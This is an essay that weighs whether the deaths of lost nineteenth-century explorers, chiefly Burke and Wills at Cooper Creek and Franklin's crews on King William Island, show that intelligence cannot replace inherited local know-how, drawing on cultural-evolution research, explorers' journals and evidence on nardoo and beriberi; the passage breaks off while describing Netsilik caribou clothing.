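# Lost European explorers as evidence that intelligence cannot replace local cultural know-how

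## The argument from lost explorers and the two theories it is meant to decide between

The lost explorer argument concerns how humans, who began as tropical apes, came to live almost everywhere on land. Its evidence is a set of expeditions, mostly European and mostly from the nineteenth century, whose members starved or fell ill in places where Indigenous people lived well. Since 2003, Joseph Henrich, Robert Boyd, Peter Richerson and other researchers in cultural evolution have inferred from these deaths that intelligence alone does not give people the know-how to survive in an unfamiliar place.

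Sir John Franklin's Arctic expedition is the usual illustration. Franklin, a Fellow of the Royal Society who knew the Arctic, sailed in 1845 to look for the Northwest Passage. Ice trapped his expedition through two winters, and all 129 men died, mainly of starvation and scurvy. In *Culture*, an essay for the Leakey Foundation, Boyd notes that the Central Inuit have fed themselves and raised children in the same region for at least 700 years, and asks why the British could not find enough food. The same question applies to Robert Burke and William Wills, who wasted away beside an Australian creek in 1861, within reach of Aboriginal camps that had plenty of fish and bread.

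Individual learning means finding things out for oneself, through observation, reasoning, or trial and error. Social learning means acquiring behaviour or knowledge by watching, copying or being taught by others. The anthropologists Henrich and McElreath illustrate the difference with mushrooms in *The Evolution of Cultural Evolution* (2003). A person who samples unfamiliar mushrooms to see which are poisonous learns individually and may be poisoned, while a person who picks only what her neighbours pick learns socially and avoids that risk.

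Other animals also learn socially, but in a more limited way. A young chimpanzee that spends time where its elders crack nuts is more likely to discover nut-cracking itself, but if it must still reinvent the details, the technique cannot grow much more complex from one generation to the next. Cumulative culture arises when learners copy the details and begin where the previous generation left off, so that knowledge and technology improve until no individual could have invented them alone. *The cultural niche* (Boyd, Richerson and Henrich, 2011) describes the Inuit bow at length as an example. Inuit bowyers had no springy timber, only driftwood, horn and antler. They made short bows that were thin from front to back and curved away from the archer when unstrung, and they lashed a web of sinew along the back to take the tension, which wood bears poorly.

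Local know-how is the skills, recipes, tools and habits that fit one environment and that people learn from those who live there, such as how to tell from the colour and texture of sea ice where it is safe to walk. Much of it is cumulative, but one lucky walker could discover some of it, such as the location of a waterhole. A stranded party might therefore die because it lacked a simple piece of local knowledge, and its death would be little evidence of what individuals can or cannot invent.

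### The cognitive niche and the cultural niche

Humans occupy a wider range than any other land animal. According to Boyd and colleagues, people left Africa between 50,000 and 60,000 years ago, reached Australia by 45,000 years ago and the Arctic Ocean by 30,000, and had nearly reached the southern tip of South America by 13,000. Local genetic change accounts for only a small part of this spread. Both sides of the dispute agree that clothing, shelters, weapons and recipes made it possible, but they disagree about where these came from.

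The cognitive niche hypothesis holds that humans spread across the world mainly because they can reason out solutions to new local problems. John Tooby and Irven DeVore introduced the term in 1987, and *The Cognitive Niche* (Pinker, 2010) sets out the idea in full. Except for fruit, almost everything an animal eats is part of another organism that has evolved to protect it with speed, armour or poison. Other species overcome these defences over many generations, by evolving better teeth or a better liver. People can work out causes and effects, so they can invent a trap or a way to remove a poison within one lifetime, too fast for the prey to evolve a new defence. Pinker describes such stratagems as "devised on the fly in endless combination suitable to the local ecology".

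The technical vocabulary comes from the psychologists Leda Cosmides and John Tooby. *Unraveling the Enigma of Human Intelligence* (2001) defines dedicated intelligence as that of a system well designed to solve a fixed set of problems, such as the desert ant's ability to walk straight home after a wandering search for food. A system has improvisational intelligence to the extent that it also has components designed to exploit "transient or novel local conditions". The standard example is the !Kung San hunters of southern Africa, which Barrett, Cosmides and Tooby (2007) take from the ethnographic record in *The Hominid Entry into the Cognitive Niche*. These hunters tip their arrows with a poison that comes only from the larvae of a single local beetle species. Natural selection cannot have built a human instinct for beetle larvae and arrows, since most people have had neither. On this account,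 the hunter's mind treats the beetle as one of a more general class, living things with usable properties, and combines this with what he knows of projectiles and prey.

This theory also relies on learning from others. Barrett and colleagues hold that improvisation is worthwhile only for a creature that knows many local facts, and that getting those facts from other people, above all through language, makes it practical to acquire so many. They even write of a "ratchet-like accumulation of knowledge". In Pinker's favourite illustration, Yanomamö hunters in the Amazon smoke armadillos out of their burrows with slow-burning crust from old termite nests, and seal the other exits. On one occasion, after the hunters had dug several holes in the wrong place, a man knotted the end of a vine, fed it down the burrow and twirled it, so that his companions could hear where the knot was and dig there.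 Pinker describes the reasoning as "some passed down from earlier generations, some improvised on the spot".

Boyd, Richerson and Henrich defend the cultural niche hypothesis, which holds that humans spread mainly because they learn from others and so accumulate solutions over generations. They grant that the average human is probably smarter than the average chimpanzee, at least in planning and causal reasoning, but claim that "none of us is nearly smart enough" to acquire all the information needed to survive in even one habitat. In their account, a population accumulates this information as people copy those who seem successful, combine what they have copied from several people, and introduce small changes and outright mistakes. The better versions persist, and nobody needs to understand why they are better.

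A case from West Greenland shows how Boyd and colleagues think this works. When firearms arrived there, hunters found that a kayak veered off course before they could put down the paddle and aim. In 1824 a prominent hunter named Jens Reimer began experimenting. He trailed a line behind the boat, which did nothing, and then fixed a half-submerged wooden plate to the stern in imitation of a European ship's rudder. The plate was noisy and its fastenings tended to fail. Younger hunters copied it anyway, but badly, and hid their crude rudders below the waterline out of embarrassment. In that position the plate kept the kayak steady enough to shoot from, and some fifty years of small improvements turned it into the modern keel. Boyd and colleagues stress the copying and the accident. A defender of the cognitive niche could reply that Reimer was reasoning about causes, as Pinker says people do,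 when he saw that a device for steering ships might steady a kayak.

The dispute is partly about how much each process contributes, but Boyd and colleagues identify a point on which the two hypotheses make opposed predictions. If improvisational intelligence produces local techniques, somebody worked out why each technique beats the alternatives, and that understanding can be passed on with the technique. If techniques instead accumulate by selective copying, people will often use them well without knowing why they work. Boyd and colleagues cite Fijian women who share taboos against eating certain toxic fish during pregnancy but explain them quite differently. They also argue, from formal models, that copying would not have made humans more adaptable if it only spared people from learning for themselves.

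### From Burke and Wills to a general argument

The explorers first appeared in this literature in 2003, when Henrich and McElreath opened a review article on cultural evolution with the story of Burke and Wills. They drew the fairly modest conclusion that humans rely heavily on social learning for large and important parts of their behaviour. They were arguing against other evolutionary approaches to human behaviour. They wrote that neither evolved mental modules nor "generalized cost-benefit calculators" enabled the starving men to work out how to make a bird snare or remove the toxins from nardoo, an Australian fern whose spore cases Aboriginal people processed and ate.

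Eight years later Boyd, Richerson and Henrich named the argument "the lost European explorer experiment" and used it against the cognitive niche hypothesis. They describe what an Inuit family had to know to survive a winter, from how to layer caribou-skin boots to how to ambush seals at their breathing holes. They think a reader marooned on King William Island in November could not work all this out alone, and they cite Franklin's crews, who starved on and around that island, as evidence that the difficulty is real.

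Henrich's book *The Secret of Our Success* (2015) gathered more such cases for a general audience and drew a broader conclusion from them. In a 2016 public lecture at the London School of Economics, also titled *The Secret of Our Success*, Henrich followed the story of Burke and Wills with the heading "It's not our intelligence". He added in the slides that any local adolescent could do what the explorers could not. In a March 2025 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, *Joseph Henrich — Humans defeated smarter species with cultural evolution*, he went further and argued that human brains are not very good at solving problems, since otherwise the lost explorers could have survived. He added that camels which escaped from one of the Australian expeditions did survive, and that their descendants still roam the interior. A camel can smell distant water and detoxify many plants in its gut.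 Henrich thinks humans have come to rely on culture for such tasks and have lost much of the physical capacity for them.

That is very different from the conclusion drawn in 2003. The explorers' deaths could support the claim that people depend heavily on what they learn from others without supporting the claim that people are poor at solving problems.

The stories have spread beyond anthropology. Hanisch's *Lost explorers* turns two of them into a school lesson for the Max Planck Institute for Evolutionary Anthropology. In June 2019 the blogger Scott Alexander discussed Henrich's book in *Book Review* on Slate Star Codex, whose readers had a strong interest in AI, and he stated the inference more bluntly than the anthropologists usually had. If clever Inuit had reasoned out how to live in the Arctic, Alexander wrote, "smart European explorers should have been able to reason it out too".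 *Limits to Learning*, a later online essay, complains that AI researchers neglect the book's implications, and it assumes that the inference is sound.

### The premises

Put in order, the argument has four premises and a conclusion.

1. **The explorers were as intelligent as the local people.** Boyd and colleagues credit Franklin's sailors with "the same improvisational intelligence as the Inuit".
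2. **They had time, motive and equipment.** Franklin's ships carried food for three years and an extensive library, and his men had two years in which to apply their wits to the place. Henrich and McElreath count seven months of exposure to the desert before Burke and Wills ran out of supplies. Both parties were trying to stay alive.
3. **The land could have fed them.** King William Island is rich in game, and the Inuit name of its main harbour, Uqsuqtuuq, means "lots of fat". At Cooper Creek the local people had enough fish to give some away.
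4. **They died for want of local know-how and not from something else.** Boyd and colleagues put the deaths of Franklin's men down to starvation and scurvy, perhaps made worse by lead from their tinned food, and trace the starvation to missing local knowledge. Henrich and McElreath say that badly prepared nardoo poisoned and starved Burke and Wills.
5. **Therefore intelligence did not supply that know-how in the time available.**

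Each premise rules out a different explanation of the deaths: that the men were unintelligent, that they had no real chance to learn, that the land was barren, or that they died from some cause, such as disease, that local skill would not have prevented. If any of these explanations is right for a given expedition, that expedition no longer supports the argument, although the others still may.

Boyd says that the British lacked the local knowledge they needed and that "two years was not enough time to acquire it". With Richerson and Henrich, he makes a stronger claim, that the adaptations of foraging peoples are "beyond the inventive capacities of individuals". A party that would have mastered seal hunting in its tenth winter is consistent with the first claim but contradicts the second. Deaths in the second or third winter are consistent with both.

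The conclusion also does not establish the cultural niche hypothesis by itself. Suppose that Inuit techniques came from many separate insights, each by someone who understood what she was doing, and that talk and teaching preserved them. Newcomers without those insights would still starve, because no crew could reproduce in two years what many inventive people had found out over centuries. Barrett and colleagues could accept that. The deaths would count against the view that cognitive ability alone explains human adaptability, which is how Boyd and colleagues word their own verdict on the combined evidence of the explorers and of isolated populations that lost useful tools. To show that know-how accumulates without understanding, Boyd and colleagues need their other evidence, such as the Fijian taboos.

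Boyd and colleagues call the explorers' fate a natural experiment, meaning a historical event that can be read as a test because it happens to vary one factor while leaving others roughly alike. Here the factor is local know-how, which the Inuit had and the sailors lacked, while both groups had human brains and faced the same ice. In a designed experiment, researchers would assign people to the two groups at random, which tends to even out all their other differences. Franklin's crews were not assigned at random, so anyone who calls their fate a natural experiment has to show that the other differences between sailors and Inuit either did not matter or favoured the sailors. Alexander argues that they favoured the sailors, because the expeditions consisted of strong young men, often selected for education and intelligence, with no children or old people to feed.

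The label also implies a claim about frequency. Boyd and colleagues write that the experiment "has been repeated many times", and that the explorers typically die or suffer terribly, or else survive through the hospitality of the local people. "Typically" has to describe all stranded parties, including those that got by unaided and whose stories are less dramatic. A collection that includes only disasters would suffer from selection bias, because its cases were chosen by their outcome, and adding more disasters would not correct it.

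## Burke and Wills at Cooper Creek, 1861

Cooper Creek is a string of waterholes in the desert near the present border between Queensland and South Australia. In 1861 the Yandruwandha people lived along this stretch. They netted fish in the waterholes, moved into the desert for food after rain and returned to the creek in droughts, as Philip Clarke describes in a chapter reprinted in Milparinka Heritage and Tourism Association's *The Yarli Project 2* (2023).

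Robert O'Hara Burke reached Cooper Creek on 11 November 1860 with the advance party of the Victorian Exploring Expedition, which had left Melbourne in August to cross the continent from south to north. He set up a depot, left four men to keep it, and went on in mid-December with William John Wills, John King and Charles Gray. They reached tidal water near the Gulf of Carpentaria in February 1861 and turned back short of food. The National Museum of Australia dates Gray's death to 17 April, four days before the others got back to the depot.

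The main witnesses to what followed were Wills and King. Wills kept a journal until the end of June, and Jackson printed most of it in *The Australian Exploring Expedition of 1860*. In September King told his story to Alfred Howitt, the leader of a relief party, who wrote it down as the *Narrative of John King*. In December King also gave evidence to a Commission of Enquiry in Melbourne. According to the transcript in Burke & Wills Web's *Minutes of Evidence*, he warned the Commission that he had been weak in mind and body when he spoke to Howitt, and said they should consult Wills's diary for the number of days.

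### The depot, Mount Hopeless and the search for nardoo

Burke, Wills and King rode into the depot on the evening of 21 April on two exhausted camels and found nobody there. The depot party had waited four months and left some nine hours earlier. They had buried food under a tree and cut the word DIG into the trunk. In *More like a picnic party*, a doctoral thesis on the expedition, Phoenix (2017) puts the stores at 99 kilograms. Wills and King wanted to follow their old track back towards the Darling River. Burke preferred to head for a station at Mount Hopeless in South Australia, about 240 kilometres away, and on 23 April they started down the creek.

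The first attempt failed within two weeks. One camel sank in a bog, the southern channels of the creek ran out into dry plains, and the second camel was dead by 10 May. Meanwhile, the Yandruwandha had been feeding the explorers. On 24 April, some Yandruwandha traded them about five kilograms of fish for a few straps and matches. On 7 May, Burke and Wills visited a camp where people brought them fish and a bread called nardoo until they could eat no more. Wills returned alone the next day, and his hosts also gave him two baked rats, which he found delicious.

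Wills now expected to live as the local people did for some months, so he needed to know where their nardoo bread came from. The nardoo fern has leaves like clover and springs up on mudflats after rain. It soon dies, leaving hard spore cases a few millimetres across on the dry ground. Wills had eaten it only as bread. On 10 May he went to look for the seed and wrote that he could not find "a single tree of it". King explains that Burke and Wills had tried to ask about it at the camp but could not make anyone understand that they wanted to see the plant. When Burke went back to try again, the people had moved on. Favenc (1908) writes in *The Explorers of Australia and their life-work* that the Yandruwandha refused to show them the plant, but King describes only a failure to communicate.

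King found nardoo by accident on 17 May, when he bent down to look at what he took for clover. The men had just begun their second attempt to reach Mount Hopeless, and they kept going. Their daily ration was one small flour cake and three sticks of dried meat. They turned back for lack of water when they were, by Wills's reckoning, 45 miles from the creek. By 24 May they were back at the creek, and Wills was calling nardoo "the staff of life".

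### The break with the Yandruwandha

On 27 May Wills set out alone for the depot to bury his journals and a note. He did not know that two of the expedition's men had come back there on 8 May, seen no sign of Burke's return, and left. About twenty Yandruwandha overtook Wills and brought him to their camp for the night, carrying his shovel and pack for him. On his return journey a man named Pitchery called him across a waterhole and gave him a pile of cooked fish, then nardoo cake and a large bowl of raw nardoo flour mixed with water to a thin paste. Wills thought he could live with these people, and on 4 June he went to their camp to try.

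During Wills's journey to the depot, Burke had quarrelled with the people whose help they needed. As King tells it, some Yandruwandha came to fish nearby and gave him and Burke fish three days running. Then one of them took an oilcloth from the explorers' hut, and Burke chased him and fired a revolver over his head. That night a large group came back, painted, calling out "white fellow" and carrying cooked fish in nets. Burke knocked the nets out of their hands and shouted to King to fire. King fired, and the visitors ran. Burke and King then gathered up the fish. King said Burke feared that if he was too friendly, they would always be at the camp.

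Phoenix's account makes the episode less baffling than most retellings do. The oilcloth was one of only two waterproof sheets the men had for freezing nights, and Burke, a former country policeman, saw nothing unusual in firing a warning shot at a thief. The Yandruwandha expected gifts in return for gifts. Wills understood this and gave them hooks, sugar and half a torn mackintosh in return for fish, whereas Burke had sent out two empty bags for them to fill.

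The hospitality continued for a few days after the shooting, which makes it harder to blame the deaths on that night. Wills stayed in the camp from 4 to 6 June, and his hosts fed him before making signs that they were going up the creek and he should go down it. They may have been angry, or just tired of a guest who brought nothing. On 8 June the three explorers, who had lost nearly all their clothes and bedding in a hut fire, struggled up the creek to join them and found their camp deserted.

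From then on they lived mainly on nardoo that they gathered, pounded and cleaned themselves, with a few crows and the last of the camel meat. By 20 June they had no other food. They were eating four or five pounds of nardoo a day between them, which Phoenix converts to 600 to 750 grams each. Wills could not stand by 22 June. In the last days of the month, at Wills's urging, Burke and King left him with water, firewood and eight days' supply of pounded nardoo and went to look for the Yandruwandha. Burke collapsed on the second day and died the next morning. Wills died alone. The National Museum of Australia dates both deaths to the end of June, while Phoenix dates Wills's to early July.

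### How King survived

The retellings differ most from the record on how King survived. In Henrich and McElreath's version, he wandered off, delusional, until local people rescued him. King's own account shows him acting with a plan. After Burke died, he found a bag of nardoo in some empty huts, enough for a fortnight. He carried three crows back to Wills but found him dead. When the nardoo ran low, he followed footprints in the sand down the creek, shooting birds as he went. The Yandruwandha heard his gun and came to meet him.

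The Yandruwandha fed King, and after four days they made signs that he should leave, as they had with Wills. King pretended not to understand, and when they moved camp he walked after them. He shot crows and hawks for them to eat. He bathed a sore on one woman's arm and treated it with silver nitrate, and she and her husband then gave him nardoo night and morning. When he took the people to Burke's body, they wept and covered it with branches. Phoenix thinks King joined them around the end of July. Howitt's party found him on 15 September, so weak that he fell over when a horseman reached him.

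King may have been confused at times, and he had reasons to make his actions sound purposeful in his own account. But he could follow tracks, bargain and nurse, and he understood that he had to attach himself to people who had food. Wills had understood this weeks earlier, but by the time he and Burke acted on it together, neither could walk far. King, by contrast, was holding out best, Wills noted on 20 June, and the food seemed to agree with him.

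### Thiaminase and beriberi

Wills could not understand why he was wasting away when he was eating plenty. On 20 June he wrote that nardoo "certainly will not agree with me in any form". On 29 June, close to death, he wrote that starving on it was "by no means very unpleasant" apart from the weakness, because it completely satisfied his appetite.

The usual modern explanation comes from Earl and McCleary, who argued in *Nature* in 1994 that the men died of beriberi, or thiamine deficiency, caused by an enzyme in the nardoo they ate. Nobody in 1861 knew that vitamins existed. Thiamine, or vitamin B1, helps the body use carbohydrates, fats and proteins, and a shortage harms the nerves and heart. The enzyme, thiaminase, cuts the thiamine molecule in two. *Pteridium aquilinum (L.) Kuhn*, a review of the toxicology of bracken, another fern that contains thiaminase, describes the chemistry. One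 type, thiaminase I, joins half of the broken vitamin to a second small molecule, so it cannot work without that molecule.

Thiaminase destroys the thiamine in nardoo and in whatever is eaten with it, but it doesn't reduce the bulk of the meal, so a man who lives on nardoo still feels full. The body stores only a few weeks' worth of thiamine. *Thiamine Deficiency in Tropical Pediatrics*, a medical review, notes that foods containing thiaminase bring on deficiency when the rest of the diet is monotonous and high in carbohydrate, which fairly describes what the explorers ate in June.

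Beriberi can attack the nerves, causing tingling, pain, unsteadiness and finally paralysis, usually from the legs upward. It can also attack the heart, causing breathlessness and swollen ankles. In a Gambian outbreak in 1988, which investigators blamed mainly on white rice, at least 140 people came to clinics with heart symptoms and 22 died, according to *A Retrospective Investigation of Thiamin and Energy Intakes Following an Outbreak*. The deaths stopped once health workers gave out thiamine. Loss of appetite was also a symptom in that outbreak, so Wills's contentment on 29 June may have been partly due to beriberi.

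Earl and McCleary had to base their diagnosis on what the explorers wrote down, and the entries fit it. Wills wrote that he struggled to cross small gullies on 1 June and was very weak on 7 June "in spite of the abundant supply of fish". On 12 June his legs were weaker, although he seemed to be digesting the nardoo better. On 14 June Burke and King were unsteady on their legs. Burke complained of great pain in his legs and back on his last walk. King never fully recovered. According to Clarke, he had lasting nerve damage in his limbs from a prolonged lack of thiamine and died in 1872 at the age of 33. The nerve damage seems to me the best medical evidence, because hunger and cold do not explain it well.

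Some of the same symptoms, however, appeared before anyone had eaten nardoo. King told the Commission that Gray had suffered from pains in his legs and back on the way home from the Gulf, that he himself then developed the same pains, and that all of them were extremely weak for about ten days before they reached the depot. Wills wrote on 26 April that a "leg-tied feeling" had gone after a few days of rest and better food. Much of that food was oatmeal, which contains thiamine, so the men may already have been short of the vitamin, in which case the nardoo worsened a deficiency that a bad diet had caused. Alternatively, the early pains may have come from hunger and walking, which would make the leg trouble in June weaker evidence for beriberi than it seems.

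Freshwater mussels are a second possible source of the enzyme, since shellfish also contain thiaminase I. Wills mentions mussels only once between late April and 25 June, when he gathered some on 28 May. Cooking also usually destroys thiaminase, so mussels can hardly have mattered much unless the men ate them far more often than he recorded.

### The missing step

If nardoo harmed the explorers and sustained the Yandruwandha, the two groups must have differed in how they prepared it or in what else they ate. Writers disagree about the preparation.

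Witnesses contradict the National Museum of Australia's account that the explorers ate nardoo raw. King says they boiled the first spore cases they gathered, because they had nothing to pound them with, and later mixed nardoo half and half with flour. Wills ate it as porridge. The Yandruwandha did serve it raw, in the bowl of paste that Pitchery brought, and Wills had the impression that they considered it a great delicacy.

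Roasting is another candidate. The Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Aboriginal Plant Use in SE Australia* describes people who roasted the spore cases, threw away the husks and ground the spores, but they lived in north-west Victoria, hundreds of kilometres from Cooper Creek. Heat is also a poor remedy for nardoo because, according to *Wernicke's encephalopathy*, a medical review of thiamine, most thiaminases break down in cooking but the one in nardoo can withstand high temperatures.

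The remaining factor is water. Clarke lists the steps as pounding, sluicing and baking, and the same medical review repeats the suggestion that the explorers soaked the nardoo too little, though it presents this as speculation. The suggestion is chemically plausible because washing could carry away some of the enzyme or the second molecule it needs, and diluting the flour would slow the reaction between them. A blog post, *dispatches from fern frontier* (2006), gives a version in which people mixed the flour with plenty of water and ate it from a mussel shell. The shell would matter because a leaf might supply the missing molecule. Pitchery's thin paste fits the idea of dilution well.

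One eyewitness account fits this explanation less well. In 1894 a naturalist named Bancroft published a description, which Clarke quotes, of Aboriginal people making nardoo bread at Annandale in south-west Queensland. They pounded the cases very quickly between two stones, mixed the flour with water, kneaded it into dough and baked it in ashes. Bancroft mentions no soaking or washing, but he may have left it out, or recipes may have differed from place to place. If he described the whole process, three Europeans with a borrowed pounding stone could have worked out something close to it by themselves.

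So it is unclear which step the men missed, and there may be no single step that made the bread safe. The Friends of the Australian National Botanic Gardens' *Burke and Wills and Nardoo* gives the account that seems most likely to me, which is that local preparation removed part of the enzyme's effect and a varied diet compensated for the rest. Fish was the obvious supplement at Cooper Creek. Howitt called nardoo the people's "stand-by" when other food was scarce, which suggests they did not normally live on it alone.

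A long tradition of eating a food does not guarantee that it is safe either, because people can know how to gather it without knowing how to make it harmless. In western Nigeria, people who eat a local caterpillar rich in thiaminase suffer outbreaks of tremor, confusion and even coma in the rainy season. Doctors can reverse the coma within three days by giving thiamine.

In late 1860 a police trooper named Lyons and a saddler named McPherson were carrying despatches to Burke when they lost their horses north of the Bulloo and ran out of food. Their Aboriginal guide, Dick, brought them back to Torowoto, about 200 miles from Menindee, left them with local people and walked for eight days to fetch help. When the rescuers arrived on 27 December, McPherson was searching the ground for nardoo and Lyons was baking it into cakes. They had lived for weeks on small amounts of it. But Phoenix adds that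 the local people had also given them waterhens and a succulent called pigface, and unlike Burke and Wills, the two men had not spent the previous months half-starved. Their survival is at least as good evidence for the value of a mixed diet as for a special way of preparing nardoo.

### Hunger, scurvy and cold

Phoenix, who worked through the surviving records and walked the expedition's whole route in 2008, rejects the claim that nardoo "poisoned" the men. Even if the beriberi diagnosis is correct, the word is misleading because it suggests that healthy men ate something toxic and died of it.

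The men had been underfed since February. On the way back from the Gulf they lived for a month on a quarter of a pound of flour a day, ten sticks of dried meat and as much portulac, a wild succulent, as they wanted. For the last fifteen days before they reached the depot, their only provisions were dried meat. At the creek they slept in rags through intensely cold nights. On 20 June Wills attributed his condition to "cold and starvation", and a diet of nardoo and the odd crow gives no reason to doubt the starvation. He was puzzled that a full stomach did not help. Thiaminase explains why it didn't, but thiamine deficiency does not rule out a shortage of protein or energy.

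Nardoo also took a lot of labour to gather and pound. Collecting it was slower and more troublesome than Wills had hoped, and King found the pounding so slow that they stretched the nardoo with flour. It was hard work even for skilled people. The neighbouring Diyari had a word meaning "always pounding", which Clarke describes as the lament of women in a drought. By late June King was gathering and pounding for all three men, until his legs gave way. Even with the same recipe, three sick men could not keep up the supply that a band with several healthy women could.

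Scurvy is a less likely explanation. It did strike the supply party that was supposed to follow Burke, whose doctor, Hermann Beckler, diagnosed it in three men who later died. But Burke's group had eaten large quantities of portulac, a plant explorers used against scurvy, and Wills picked more on 31 May. His journal mentions no bleeding gums or reopened wounds. Scurvy could still have contributed, since the men's vitamin C may have been running low again by late June and scurvy can cause leg pain.

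### How capable and how well prepared they were

The case for the explorers' intelligence rests mostly on Wills. In *Successful Exploration Through the Interior of Australia* (1863), his father writes that Wills trained as a surgeon's apprentice and studied practical chemistry in London under John Stenhouse, who was then analysing foods sold in the shops and found him useful. His father was proud and grieving, but he also prints Stenhouse's testimonial to Wills's proficiency. Few people in 1861 would have been better prepared to work out what was wrong with a flour.

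Wills's journal shows that an able man tried to find a safe way to eat nardoo and made no progress in the time he had. On 15 June he decided to eat less of it and chew tobacco, in the hope of "some change in the system", and his remark that the food disagreed with him "in any form" implies that he had tried it in several. But he was already ill, the harm took weeks to show, and he could not tell its effects apart from those of hunger, cold and constipation. Estimating how many trials it would take to find a safe recipe under such conditions requires models and experiments.

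Burke had been a soldier and a police inspector. The National Museum of Australia notes that he had no experience of exploration and no skill in surveying or navigation. Favenc thought Burke owed his appointment to influence and popularity, and called all four men who went to the Gulf utterly inexperienced in bushcraft. That description is harsh on Wills, who had worked as a shepherd and surveyor in the colony, but King was 23 and had been in Australia for only a year.

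Beckler told the Commission, in the same *Minutes of Evidence*, that the well-funded expedition was as well equipped as any exploring party that had ever left the colonies. But the men didn't have most of that equipment when they needed it, because Burke had left the bulk of the stores at Menindee on the Darling and more at the depot. When the second camel died, they cut it up with two broken knives and a lancet. They also had no fishing nets. A committee in Melbourne later asked King why they had not got nets from the Yandruwandha, and Phoenix quotes his answer that they had no need of them: "When we found they were fishing, we compelled them to give us some."

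Much of the official inquiry concerned the late supply party and the men who left the depot too early. Those failures also matter to the lost explorer argument, because Burke, Wills and King would probably have gone home without learning any more about nardoo if the depot party had waited one more day. Clarke instead stresses that Burke took no Aboriginal guide beyond the Bulloo River, short of Cooper Creek. A guide like Dick might not have known the creek, but he would have had a better chance of asking the people there how to make bread.

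### Which premises the case supports

The case best supports the premise that the land could have fed the explorers. About 200 Yandruwandha camped near the depot while Burke was in the north. At the end of May, Wills walked over ground that was black with spore cases, and there were bagfuls of fish. The one reservation is that the Yandruwandha moved camp often and did not want to feed three strangers indefinitely.

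The case also supports the premise about intelligence, if intelligence means general ability and education. Wills had both and still did not know that nardoo grew on the ground.

The premise that the men had enough time, motive and equipment is weaker. They certainly wanted to live, but Henrich and McElreath count their seven months of exposure to the desert from the first arrival at Cooper Creek in November, and for most of that period the party was marching across the continent on its own rations. King told the Commission that they saw plenty of game on the way north but were too busy pushing on to hunt it. Their serious effort to live off the creek began around 7 May and was over by the end of June. The three weakened men had about seven weeks, and they spent part of that time on another attempt to leave.

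The case partly supports the claim that Burke and Wills died because they lacked local know-how. Better knowledge of nardoo would probably have helped, and so would the skill and the nets to catch fish. But an earlier rescue, warmer clothes or a steadier friendship with the Yandruwandha might also have saved them, even if they had never learned to process local food. Similarly, King survived because people who had food shared it with him, and nothing in his narrative suggests that anyone taught him a better way to make nardoo bread.

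## Franklin's crews on King William Island, 1846 to 1848

Wills kept a journal almost until he died and King lived to answer questions, but nobody survived Sir John Franklin's expedition. Searchers have found almost nothing that its members wrote, so historians have to reconstruct the deaths of 129 men from one sheet of paper, scattered bones and belongings, two wrecks, and the testimony of Inuit who met the sailors or found their bodies.

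### From the Thames to the march south

Franklin sailed in May 1845 with two ships, *Erebus* and *Terror*, and food for three years. Crew numbers vary between retellings because 134 men left England, but five went home from Greenland. The other 129 spent their first winter at Beechey Island, far north of King William Island, and three died there. In 1846 the ships sailed about 300 miles south down Peel Sound, until ice trapped them in September off the north-west coast of King William Island.

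In 1859, searchers found a printed form in a stone cairn with two messages written on it. Bayne (2020) describes both in *Why Ross Survived When Franklin Died*. Lieutenant Graham Gore came ashore with seven others in May 1847 and left the first message near Victory Point, ending it "all well". Franklin died the next month. The ships stayed stuck in the ice that summer and drifted only about 25 miles. On 22 April 1848 the crews abandoned the ships. Three days later Francis Crozier, now in command, and James Fitzjames, captain of *Erebus*, added the second message. Nine officers and fifteen men were dead, and the 105 survivors were setting out for Back's Great Fish River on the mainland, over 200 miles away.

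Boyd and colleagues date the expedition to 1845–1846 and say it spent the winter of 1846 at King William Island. The ships lay in the ice there for two winters, and the men had been away for almost three years when they began to walk. This matters because food for three years would have lasted until about May 1848. Boyd and colleagues allow two years for learning, but the men had about nineteen months, and throughout that time they had ships to sleep in, stoves to melt their drinking water and naval rations to eat. They only had to live without the ships from April 1848. The officers might have foreseen this from their remaining food and started to practise earlier, but nobody knows whether they did.

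Twenty-one men died between the winter at Beechey Island and the start of the march, so a failure to live off the land cannot by itself explain their deaths. Officers died at more than twice the rate of the men, and nobody has established why. More than a third of the officers were dead by the time the party set out.

Inuit supplied most of what is known about the march. In 1854 some told John Rae, a traveller for the Hudson's Bay Company, that seal hunters had met a large party of exhausted white men dragging sledges and a boat, and that people had later found corpses, some with signs of cannibalism. Rae's informants had not seen this themselves, and the British public refused to believe the part about cannibalism. In 1859 Leopold McClintock, who led the search that found the crews' note, heard from Inuit on the island that the sailors "fell down and died as they walked".

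Inuit said that the ships had stayed afloat for a long time and that one had sunk in shallow water in Queen Maud Gulf, south of King William Island. Parks Canada nevertheless concentrated its search north-west of the island, near the ships' last recorded position, and found nothing. In 2014 archaeologists found a piece of naval metalwork on the shore of the Adelaide Peninsula, and searchers found *Erebus* just offshore. In 2016 Sammy Kogvik, an Inuit member of a search team, suggested looking off the island's south-west coast, and the team found *Terror* there.

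Both wrecks lie well south of where the crews left the ships. Drifting ice could have carried the ships there, or some of the men could have gone back aboard. If they did, the usual account of a single march that ended within weeks is wrong, and some of the crew may have lived another winter or longer.

At least 20 percent of the 105 men died around Erebus Bay, on the west coast of the island, according to ArcticToday's *DNA research on Franklin crew's remains sheds new light on mystery*. One of them was John Gregory, the engineer of *Erebus*, whose remains researchers identified in 2021 using DNA from a living descendant. The University of Waterloo says he died 75 kilometres south of the ship where he had spent three years, less than a quarter of the way to the river. Either these men were already very weak when they set out, or they had turned back.

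The same research group identified Fitzjames in 2024 and four more sailors in 2026. The University of Waterloo's *DNA matches identify four more sailors from Franklin expedition* reports that three of the four, William Orren, David Young and John Bridgens, also died at Erebus Bay. The fourth, Harry Peglar, a senior seaman from *Terror*, died 130 kilometres away on the island's south coast. He was carrying a pocketbook of poems and notes, almost the only other writing found from the expedition.

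### Caribou clothing and seal hunting

King William Island lies in the territory of the Netsilik, one of the Central Inuit peoples. Winters there are windy, with average monthly temperatures between −25 °C and −35 °C. Hunting in such weather requires tailored clothing.

The best Netsilik winter clothes were made of caribou skin, because caribou hairs are full of air and insulate better than the fur of a seal or polar bear. The skins had to come from animals killed in autumn, when the fur was the right thickness. Women stretched, scraped and moistened each hide several times until it was pliable. They made thread by cleaning, shredding and twisting sinew from along the caribou's spine. They sewed with fine bone needles that made holes narrower than the thread, so the thread filled them. They used a special double stitch to make footwear waterproof.

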